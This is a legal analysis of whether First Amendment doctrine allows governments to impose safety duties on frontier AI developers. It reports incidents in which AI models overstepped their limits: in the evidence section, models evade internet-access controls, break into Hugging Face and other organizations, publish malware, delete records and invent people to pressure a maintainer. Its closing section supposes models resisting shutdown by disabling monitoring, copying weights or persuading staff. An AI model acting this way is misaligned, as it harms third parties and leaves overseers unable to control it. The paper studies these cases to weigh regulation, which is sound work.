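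Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, similarly compare a company that picks sources and corrects answers to a publisher who sets up a newspaper to report reliably. But they admit that the argument may prove too much, because a company's hiring and budgeting also influence what it publishes, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions. They conclude that the question of developers' own rights may be hard and that courts may not need to answer it.

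The law professor Peter Salib, who also advised the Center for AI Safety, rejects the comparison in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He argues that someone who speaks through software has to choose a message and then work to keep the software on it, as the designer of a video game about life under a totalitarian state does. Developers of general models aim for the opposite, a system that can discuss anything. Further training can give a model values or a style, but these are too general to amount to a message. If a Buddhist developer trained a model to hold Buddhist values, it would still chat about the weather and the history of the Yucatán, and it would often express opinions the developer does not share.

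Salib seems right about most of what a model produces, but his argument requires a more specific message than *Hurley* did. The Gemini episode suggests that at least some training choices could pass even the Spence test, if a company meant to promote a view and the public recognized it. At a September 2026 panel, Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, said that some of what developers do to build chatbots is expressive and that no extreme answer is correct (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026).

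A developer challenging a safety duty also has to show that the duty burdens its expressive choices. Testing whether a model helps people make nerve agents does not require the developer to give up any of the values it trained into the model. The editorial argument is stronger against a law that dictates what a model must refuse to discuss, but the enacted state laws leave most of those choices to the developer.

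### Model weights

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) applied the Spence test to model weights in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. They argue that weights fail both halves of the test. No one intends to convey a message through weights, they say, because a training process sets the numbers. No one would understand a message either, because people cannot read weights. Leading specialists had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model.

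Critics of SB 1047 answered that weights are a kind of code and that code is speech. In cases including *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), federal appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects code that programmers write, but they applied intermediate scrutiny to rules aimed at what the code does. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers write source code partly for each other to read. So even if a court accepted the analogy, it would probably apply nothing stricter than O'Brien review, as long as the law restricted weights because of what a model can do.

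A developer could also try to avoid the Spence test by arguing that weights are information. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and disseminating information is speech, and a table of rainfall figures does not need a particularized message to qualify. Researchers download weights to study them, but the state would answer that most people who download weights run them and learn nothing from the numbers themselves, so publishing weights is more like distributing a machine than publishing a table. No court appears to have decided which description is right. The developer would have a stronger argument if it published the weights alongside research that other scientists could not check without them.

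A developer might argue instead that releasing a model openly is a protest against corporate control of AI. That could satisfy the first half of the Spence test. Under *Rumsfeld*, the developer would still have to show that people would understand the release as a protest without an explanation, which is harder because companies also publish weights for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Model outputs

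Outputs look much more like speech, since they consist largely of sentences. Salib argues that the First Amendment protects the speech of particular people and that an output is not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights.

Salib argues that a model's outputs are not the protected speech of its developers, its users, the model itself or the company. Developers do not speak through outputs because they neither choose nor predict them. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI knows anything about the subject. If an output matches what its developer thinks, that is a coincidence. Users do not speak through outputs either, because they ask a model questions to get something they had not thought of. The model itself has no constitutional rights under current law. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of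 the people who make it up, so if none of them is speaking, the corporation is not speaking.

The argument needs every one of these steps to hold, so its opponents need only show that the law burdens one person's rights. Volokh and colleagues contest the step about developers. They point out that companies design models to produce content that people understand, and train them to produce some kinds of content and avoid others. If a small group carefully tunes a model to express the group's views, the output may well convey those views. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, agrees that AI has no rights but thinks a company that produces it might count as the speaker. He is more doubtful about a system that acts independently, and suggests that restricting Frankenstein's monster would probably not violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights.

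Salib may be right about the rootworm answer but wrong about answers that a company has deliberately shaped. A safety law mostly concerns outputs that no developer wants to claim, such as working instructions for a biological weapon. A developer whose published policies forbid its model to produce such instructions could hardly argue that they are its own message. But it could argue that a broadly drafted law would also make it suppress answers about ordinary biology.

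### People who read and write with a model

Most defenders of speech protection for AI rely more on the rights of the people who use it. The main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law based on the rights of the American addressee, without relying on any right of the foreign sender. Volokh and colleagues reason that if readers have a protected interest in receiving foreign propaganda and the works of dead authors such as Aristotle, they also have a protected interest in receiving a chatbot's answers. Barthold also considers the right to receive information the strongest ground for protection.

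Sunstein considers a hypothetical law forbidding AI to make negative statements about the president. If only speakers' rights counted, and AI has none, the government could pass that law, a result Sunstein calls "abhorrent." Salib and colleagues agree that courts would rightly strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government, so the two sides disagree more about how much protection the First Amendment gives than about whether it applies.

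Salib answers that readers do have rights, but weak ones when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to let into the country. The Supreme Court recognized their interest in hearing him but ruled for the government because the government had given a legitimate and bona fide reason for excluding him. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court upheld a California rule that prevented journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews. If only these weaker rights protect AI outputs, a state could regulate the outputs for a legitimate and bona fide reason without having to show narrow tailoring.

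Sunstein considers *Kleindienst* a special case because it concerned immigration. Salib replies with another immigration case, *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court gave much more protection to a foreign union organizer facing deportation. Salib thinks the cases differ because the organizer already lived in the United States and so had speech rights. The comparison shows that a speaker's rights add protection, but not that listeners get so little outside immigration and prisons, two areas where courts defer to officials on many kinds of rights. *Lamont* also counts against Salib, who reads it as a case about forcing people to identify themselves as readers of propaganda. That reading is possible, but the Court rested its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights.

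People also use AI to research, draft and edit their writing. Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a video camera. Several federal appeals courts have protected the right to film police officers in public because filming helps people speak later, even though a camera is not a speaker. Volokh and colleagues would give AI the same full protection that the internet receives. Salib agrees that models can be tools for speech, but puts them in the same class as loudspeakers and campsites, which governments may regulate under intermediate scrutiny. On Salib's view, a safety duty that limited a useful writing tool would face the O'Brien test or the closely related test from *Ward*.

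A developer relying on users' interests would still have to show that the duty affects those interests. A ban on releasing a model plainly does. A requirement to keep test records might affect them only by raising costs or delaying a release, and a court could find that effect too slight to count. The court would consider whether users have other adequate ways to communicate at a later stage of the analysis.

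### What courts have said about AI

The Supreme Court's most direct remarks on the subject are in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decide what is hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice, but she did not answer the question, which concerned using AI to moderate content.

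Federal trial judge Anne Conway considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." Barthold's paper traces this reasoning to Barrett's concurrence and criticizes it at length, arguing that a human choice somewhere in the process should be enough for First Amendment protection. By that standard, a library would keep its protection even though no librarian knows everything in its books.

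It is easy to read too much into *Garcia*. Conway declined to treat the outputs as speech at that stage of the case, so the company could raise the argument again with more evidence. She also let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. The claims also involved private injury, whereas a safety statute regulates a developer before anyone is hurt.

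Later rulings have not settled the matter. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated social media platforms' blocking of content as protected but their recommending of it as unprotected, according to Techdirt's highly critical account, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). That distinction could hurt developers if courts extended it to AI, because a chatbot's answer is arguably closer to a recommendation than to blocking. A developer's refusal policies would have a stronger claim to protection.

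The most relevant pending case concerns a Minnesota law that bars companies from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, calling the law a content-based restriction on speech. In September the trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's speech claim was likely to succeed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Appeals judges usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before granting this kind of relief, so the order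 is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it does not establish that AI outputs are speech.

OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, disputes that defense and says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

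### Challenging a whole statute

*Moody* also makes it harder for a developer to challenge an entire safety law at once. The lower courts had concentrated on a few familiar uses of the Florida and Texas laws, such as Facebook's main feed. Under Kagan's opinion, a court hearing a facial challenge must work out everything a law covers and decide which applications violate the First Amendment. It can strike down the law only if those applications are substantial relative to the legitimate ones. The result may differ even among one company's services, since curating a feed involves more editorial judgment than delivering a private message. AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech Savvy Justice Barrett* notes that Barrett called the analysis "daunting, if not impossible" when a law covers many platforms and functions.

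A frontier safety law covers a similar mix of activities. The same testing duty might apply to a public chatbot, a model that a company uses only for its own engineering, and a model that designs proteins. Even if the duty burdened speech when applied to the chatbot, a court would have to weigh that application against the others. A developer would probably do better with an as-applied challenge, where it could describe one model, explain what was expressive about it, and identify what the duty prevented anyone from saying.

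### Three possible outcomes

A court could decide that a safety duty burdens no expression and apply only rational-basis review, with no First Amendment review. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court declined to apply O'Brien when New York closed an adult bookstore over prostitution on the premises, because the illegal conduct had no expressive element. Duties to secure weights against theft or to test an internal model are the most likely to be treated this way.

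A court could instead find only an incidental burden on speech and apply O'Brien, perhaps because it views weights as functional code or models as tools for speech. Salib and colleagues expect safety rules like those in SB 1047 to survive that review, but their argument about how closely the rules fit the danger needs separate examination.

The developer's best outcome is stricter review, but it would have to persuade a court that the duty restricts protected speech and does so because of what the speech says. Barthold argues that most current proposals to regulate AI outputs do this, but the paper is mainly about bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-generated expert advice.

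A judge may be able to avoid choosing between the first two outcomes by assuming that the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in *O'Brien*, *Clark* and *TikTok*. If the law passes the O'Brien test, the government wins either way, and the court avoids setting a precedent about a technology that may soon work differently. But a court that thought a safety duty would fail the test could not strike it down based on an assumption. It would first have to decide whether the developer or its users had a speech interest.

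## Government power and the interest in preventing catastrophic harm

If a court decides or assumes that a safety duty burdens speech, the government must show that it has the power to impose the duty and that the duty furthers an important or substantial interest. Congress and the states should both be able to show that power, although a court could still strike down a state law on grounds unrelated to speech. Hardly anyone disputes that preventing mass casualties is important, but there is disagreement about how much evidence the government needs that frontier models could cause them.

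### Federal and state power

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the main one relevant here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. Frontier developers sell access to their models nationwide, so a federal testing or protocol duty would fall comfortably within that power. Congress could also cite its national-security powers, much as it relied on its power to raise armies in *O'Brien*. It doesn't need those powers to meet *O'Brien*'s first requirement, but a national-security purpose may make judges more willing to accept Congress's view of the danger, as in *TikTok*.

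A federal agency also needs statutory authority to impose safety duties. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how developers might challenge a federal licensing scheme for frontier models and concludes that Congress would first have to pass new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. That doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

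States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect residents' health, safety and welfare without needing a grant of power from the federal Constitution. The police power supports building codes and rules for chemical plants, and it would support a duty to keep a model from helping someone make a nerve agent. California is already using its general authority against OpenAI, which its attorney general sued on November 15, 2026, for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

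Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, argued that if frontier models are as dangerous as some people claim, the federal government should regulate them rather than California. That may be sensible policy, but O'Brien does not require that the government that regulates be the one best placed to do so. The argument has legal force only if federal law displaces the state law or the state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

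### Preemption and interstate commerce

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, an effect lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, or a court can infer preemption from a conflict with a federal scheme. Courts normally treat preemption as a separate claim from an O'Brien challenge, although a preempted law could also be described as outside the state's constitutional power, and so as failing O'Brien's first requirement. Because the claim is separate, a developer with a good preemption claim could win without showing any burden on speech, however strong the state's evidence of danger.

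As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI safety laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes efforts to override them by other means. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force solely to contest such laws. The order also denies some federal broadband money to any state whose AI rules count as "onerous." In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

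Neither the order nor the policy statement can repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or a federal law already forbids what the state has done, and the judge does not have to accept the commission's reading of a statute.

The FRONTIER Act could change this, but its preemption clause is unsettled. The July bill would have barred new state obligations. Broadband Breakfast reports that Rep. Trahan's November summary instead calls for "floor preemption," which would keep more protective state laws and displace weaker ones. Someone would still have to decide whether, for example, Illinois's audit is more protective than a federal audit designed differently. The next Congress will probably settle the wording, and Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026).

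Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts read Congress's power over commerce as an implied limit on the states, even when Congress has not acted. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It concerned California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). Justice Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine targets laws that purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

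*Ross* helps the states considerably because their safety laws treat local and outside developers alike. California's law is also hard to see as protecting local industry, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. The laws could still be challenged under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* could not agree on how to apply *Pike*, but a majority preserved the test, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out.

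A developer's best argument under *Pike* is that it trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state sets the national rule. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state a user is in and comply there. A developer can block New Yorkers from a chatbot, but training a separate model or securing a separate set of weights for them would be very expensive. That expense would matter a good deal for a state-imposed training requirement and much less for a duty to publish a document.

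### How much proof Turner requires

The Supreme Court explained in two cable television cases what a law must do to further an important interest. A 1992 federal statute required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. Congress feared that cable operators would otherwise drop the stations, which would then lose the audience and advertising they needed to survive. The operators objected that the statute interfered with their choice of programming.

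In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court found the statute content-neutral and applied O'Brien. It agreed that preserving free local television, spreading information from many sources and promoting fair competition were important aims. But Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices on this point, said the government also had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve them "in a direct and material way." He acknowledged that legislators have to make forecasts "for which complete empirical support may be unavailable." The Court sent the case back because the record did not yet show that local broadcasting was in real danger.

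The parties spent 18 months gathering more evidence. In 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute by five votes to four in a second *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*. Kennedy wrote that a court's "sole obligation" was to make sure that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, so judges did not have to believe that Congress was right. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in dissent that the majority had misapplied intermediate scrutiny and that courts still had to examine the government's case independently.

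In the 1997 *Turner* decision, the majority considered evidence gathered after the statute passed as well as what Congress had known. That could matter for the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because the governors all signed them before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026. *Turner* suggests that a state could still use the intrusion to support its law. A developer would reply that legislators cannot have relied on an event they did not know about, so a state would be wise to present the intrusion as confirming an earlier prediction.

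State legislatures may get less deference than Congress. Kennedy gave two reasons for deferring to Congress: it is better than courts at collecting and weighing complex facts, and courts owe respect to its lawmaking authority. The first reason also covers a state legislature that holds serious hearings, but the second is mainly about relations between branches of the federal government. *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986) gives states some support. It let a city restrict the location of adult cinemas based on other cities' experience, provided the city reasonably believed the evidence was relevant. By the same reasoning, New York would not have to wait for an incident within the state before legislating.

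### The causal proof in Brown

California received no such deference in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it defended a ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny because the ban depended on what the games depicted. California offered psychological studies linking the games to aggression and argued, citing *Turner*, that its legislature could rely on competing studies to predict harm.

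Justice Antonin Scalia answered that *Turner* concerned a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, he wrote, the state bears the risk of uncertainty. The studies found a correlation but did not prove that the games caused aggression, and the effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of cartoons. The state had conceded that it could not show a direct causal link, and the Court refused to accept "ambiguous proof," as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) reported. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have deferred to the legislature based on much the same studies.

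How much proof a court demands therefore depends heavily on the level of scrutiny. The Washington Legal Foundation (2011) contrasted *Turner* with *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 case in which the Court needed only a rational basis to uphold a limit on selling sexual magazines to minors, though nobody had shown that the magazines harmed them. A state defending a safety duty would prefer to be judged under *Ginsberg* but would expect *Turner* to apply, and it would try hard to avoid *Brown*.

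### The record a government could offer in 2026

A government can now point to intrusions into real companies' computers that frontier models carried out without human direction. A few years ago, it would have had to rely mostly on laboratory results and expert warnings.

The most serious incident began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. As OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. An earlier notice from OpenAI (2026) said they also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

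The OpenAI incident is good evidence for duties to monitor models and to report the risks of using them internally. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law covering only public models would not have applied to it. The incident also supports a duty to report incidents. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance.

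Anthropic's incidents bear more on testing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The company later found a fourth incident. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

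In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe, and described new tests for the behavior. A state could cite this to justify requiring better testing. A developer could cite the same admission to argue that testing does not alleviate the harm. That argument depends on how reliably tests reveal risk.

The government would also want evidence from someone other than the companies. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, a model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found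 no resulting harm. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why the model had attempted the attack. The incident supports both outside evaluation and protocols for how evaluators contain the models they test.

Both organizations had to stop the models quickly. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, and OpenAI deactivated its research prototype. These responses are the most direct support for a duty to keep a shutdown capability. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cites the hacks as the reason for urgency. A court would give more weight to hearings and committee findings than to a sponsor's television interview.

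Litigation may add more incidents to the record. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against five developers, alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A complaint isn't proof, but developers have disclosed some similar events, including OpenAI agents breaking into or probing American and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The public learned of many of these events because developers chose to look for and disclose them, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

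Developers' own statements may be the hardest evidence for a developer that sues to answer. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in September, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and withheld a new one over safety concerns. Either company would struggle to call the danger conjectural. These statements mainly support protocol duties, because the companies were deciding when a model is too risky to train or release, and a protocol is supposed to settle that in advance. A trade group or smaller developer could fairly reply that it never said any of this, and that large companies gain by making their products sound powerful.

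Most of this evidence concerns models acting on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes deliberate misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber and biological cases. These cases support protocol duties to test for dangerous capabilities and maintain safeguards against misuse. The biological evidence is less conclusive than the cyber evidence. A blocked attempt shows that somebody was willing to misuse a model but does not establish that the model would have made an attack possible.

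AISI also found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models made them safer, but that further training by a user might undo this. That supports requiring a developer to assess its safeguards before releasing a model's weights, because it cannot recall the weights afterward.

### Whether catastrophe is still only a forecast

None of these incidents came close to causing the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the state laws target. A skeptic can accept that every incident happened and still say that mass-casualty harm is a prediction. Rinehart made a similar objection in 2024, calling the premise that advanced models will pose a threat "highly contested." President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026, although Lau and colleagues report that he signed a safety accord with AI executives later that month.

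The details of the incidents also support the skeptics. The tests involved hacking exercises with safeguards turned off, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. AISI cautioned that it could not yet say how likely the behavior was in other settings.

The government replies that *Turner* lets legislatures act on predictions, and that *TikTok* did not require proof that the feared harm had already happened. Mark and Scher add a practical argument for acting early. They note that governments have tended to regulate after disasters, as when the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and they think waiting could be fatal with a sufficiently capable AI system. But however large the possible disaster, a legislature still needs evidence that it might happen, because otherwise speculation about any sufficiently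 severe harm would satisfy *Turner*.

The inference is strongest for cyberattacks and loss of control. The state laws list both as routes to catastrophe, and in 2026 both happened on a small scale. A legislature need only predict that a more capable model could do much more damage in the same way. That seems reasonable, and a court applying *Turner* would probably accept it. The government would have to rely more on capability tests and expert judgment for biological weapons. A court might well accept those too, but the developer would have more to dispute.

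Under *Brown*, the outcome would be much less certain. AISI is cautious about likelihood, and that kind of uncertainty counted against California. But the government would have a stronger case on causation than California had, because OpenAI and Anthropic accept that their models carried out the intrusions, while California had to prove that games changed how children behaved.

A government could also defend a duty by pointing to a smaller harm. Warren upheld the draft-card law largely because it made the draft easier to administer, for instance by simplifying correspondence with draft boards. AI models have already broken into other people's computers, and preventing that is surely at least as important. But the state laws focus on catastrophes, so a judge might doubt that legislators were trying to prevent ordinary break-ins.

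Finally, the government has to show that the duty would help. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a developer could cite that as evidence that protocol laws do not work. One failure does not prove much, since a useful law need not prevent every accident. But SB 53 lets a developer choose most of its own precautions, so California would have to explain how following a self-written protocol makes an intrusion less likely. It could more easily explain how a direct duty to monitor internal tests or keep a shutdown capability would do so. The best evidence from 2026 therefore supports precautions that the enacted state laws mostly leave to developers' own protocols.

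## Whether safety duties are unrelated to suppressing expression

A state that has shown a real danger from frontier models must also show that its interest in preventing that danger is unrelated to suppressing expression. This requirement matters most because a law that fails it faces strict scrutiny instead of the O'Brien test. The state would then bear the burden of proof that California failed to meet in *Brown*.

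Safety duties are hard to classify because a frontier model does most things by producing text. The same model can write commands that disable a hospital's computers and an essay defending anarchism. A state is allowed to try to stop the attack but not the essay, and a law about "dangerous outputs" could cover both.

### Harm from a message and harm from an act

In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how a law fails this requirement. Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag at a protest outside Dallas City Hall during the 1984 Republican convention. Nobody was hurt, though several witnesses testified that the burning had seriously offended them. Texas prosecuted Johnson for desecrating a venerated object, and a trial court sentenced him to a year in prison and a $2,000 fine.

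Texas gave two reasons for convicting Johnson for burning a flag. One was to prevent breaches of the peace, but Justice William Brennan, writing for a 5–4 majority, found that no disturbance had occurred or threatened to occur. Texas also had another law against breaching the peace. The state's other reason was to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity. Brennan held that this interest concerned expression, because burning a flag damages the symbol only if people take a message from it. Someone who burned a torn flag to dispose of it would not have broken the Texas law. Johnson's guilt depended on the "likely communicative impact" of what he did, so the Court set O'Brien aside, applied its most exacting scrutiny and ruled for him.

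The law professor John Hart Ely had suggested in a 1975 article on flag desecration that courts sort such cases by asking whether the harm comes from how people react to a message or would arise even if the conduct communicated nothing. The draft system lost O'Brien's card whether or not anyone understood why he had burned it, while Johnson's flag burning threatened what Texas wanted to protect only because the crowd understood his message.

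Wattad (2012), in *John Hart Ely*, explains that Ely saw no point in separating speech from conduct, since burning a flag in protest is entirely both. Ely also thought that a law could fail this part of O'Brien and still be valid. A court would then ask whether the speech belonged to a category that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, instead of weighing the interests in the particular case. That could matter a good deal for weapons instructions.

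A law can target harm from a message without mentioning speech. Volokh's *Speech as Conduct* gives the example of a general ban on interfering with the draft. The state may punish someone who violates the ban by blocking the entrance to a draft office, but not someone who violates it by publishing a book that persuades people to resist. Coenen (2023) makes a similar point about breach-of-the-peace laws, which mostly concern behavior unrelated to speech but also punish speech that provokes a violent response. So a statute that requires developers to prevent "catastrophic harm" could be content-neutral when applied to one danger and content-based when applied to another.

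Another theory is more favorable to the government. In *Speech Facilitating Conduct*, Campbell (2016) argues that when conduct is not itself expressive, the First Amendment applies only to rules that target speech. A special tax on newspapers targets speech, while a child labor law that happens to cover newspapers does not. On this view, a rule about how companies secure and test powerful software would not raise a First Amendment problem merely because some of the software produces text.

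### Two sign codes

Ely asks why the government wants to regulate, but courts now look at a law's text first because of a dispute over church signs in Gilbert, Arizona. The town let people display "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit. Signs directing people to an event, such as a church service, could be no larger than six square feet and could stay up only from 12 hours before the event until an hour after it. A small church that met in borrowed buildings broke the time limit, and the church and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued the town.

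The appeals court upheld the code because the town had nothing against the church's message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a court must check whether a law's text draws distinctions based on a message before it considers the government's reasons, and that an innocent reason does not make such a law content neutral. A law that singles out a topic is content based even if it treats every viewpoint on that topic alike. Thomas added that some laws draw these distinctions subtly, by defining speech by its "function or purpose." Read broadly, that phrase would cover many rules about AI outputs, since "instructions that would help someone make a weapon" defines text by its function.

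The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed what counts as a content-based rule in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin prohibited new signs that advertised things located elsewhere and refused to let a company convert its existing ones to digital displays. The appeals court held that the rule was content-based because an official had to read a billboard to learn whether it advertised something on the premises. Justice Sotomayor, writing for five justices, rejected that reasoning because the Court has long allowed neutral limits on solicitation, even though an official must hear a request for money to recognize it. The message on an Austin billboard mattered only because it showed where the advertised thing was. Sotomayor warned, however, that a legislature cannot escape strict scrutiny by replacing an obvious restriction on a topic with a "function or purpose" proxy that achieves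 the same result.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, dissented, maintaining that any law is content-based if it draws distinctions based on the message a speaker conveys. Justice Breyer joined the majority but would have relaxed the rule further. He pointed out that laws on drug labels, securities disclosures, workplace safety warnings and signs at petting zoos depend on content, yet no one suspects them of censorship. A duty to test AI models for particular dangers could reasonably be added to that list, but no other justice joined Breyer's opinion.

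### Four risks that a safety protocol may cover

When a model carries out a cyberattack, the harm happens in the computers. The commands it types are text, but a machine executes them and nobody has to read them. Courts have recognized this difference even in cases that favored programmers. Mark and Scher report that in *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over encryption software, the federal appeals court declined to treat object code as speech because it instructs a computer rather than informing people. A duty to test for autonomous hacking therefore looks about as unrelated to expression as the ban on destroying draft cards.

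Some hacking works by deceiving people, as when the model in AISI's exercise invented people to pressure a software maintainer. A law that singled out that tactic would target a harm that comes partly from what the maintainer believed. But a state's interest in keeping intruders out of computers is the same whether the intruder guesses a password or tricks someone into revealing it.

A model that resists shutdown might disable monitoring software or copy its weights to another machine. Its developer loses control of it regardless of what the model writes, so a duty to test for this behavior does not depend on any message. A model could also resist by persuading an employee to leave it running. That would be communication, but the employee works for the developer subject to the duty, and the developer would struggle to show a First Amendment interest in being deceived by its own model.

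Instructions for a biological weapon do no harm until somebody reads, understands and follows them. Ely's question therefore suggests that a law against them is content-based. Volokh would probably agree, since he groups harm from informing people with harm from persuading or offending them. In *Johnson*, however, Texas wanted to protect what the flag meant, while a state worried about pathogens does not care what anyone thinks of them. A state might call the eventual attack a "secondary effect." That idea let a city treat its zoning rule for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the rule was aimed at problems such as neighborhood crime. But an attack that someone carries out by following instructions is hard to separate from what the instructions say.

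The answer changes if the model orders the materials and operates the laboratory equipment itself. Nobody would then need to learn anything from its text, and the case would resemble the cyberattack. As models do more of this work, states will find it easier to defend a rule about biological weapons as a rule about conduct.

With manipulation, the effect on a person's mind is itself the harm. A law ordering developers to keep their models from being too persuasive about elections would be close to the Texas flag law. California has already lost a similar case over AB 2839, a statute that restricted "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio and video about elections. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, recounts that the court applied strict scrutiny because the statute regulated speech by its content. The court struck it down partly because the statute covered anything "reasonably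 likely" to cause harm and partly because California could have answered deceptive material with education and more speech.

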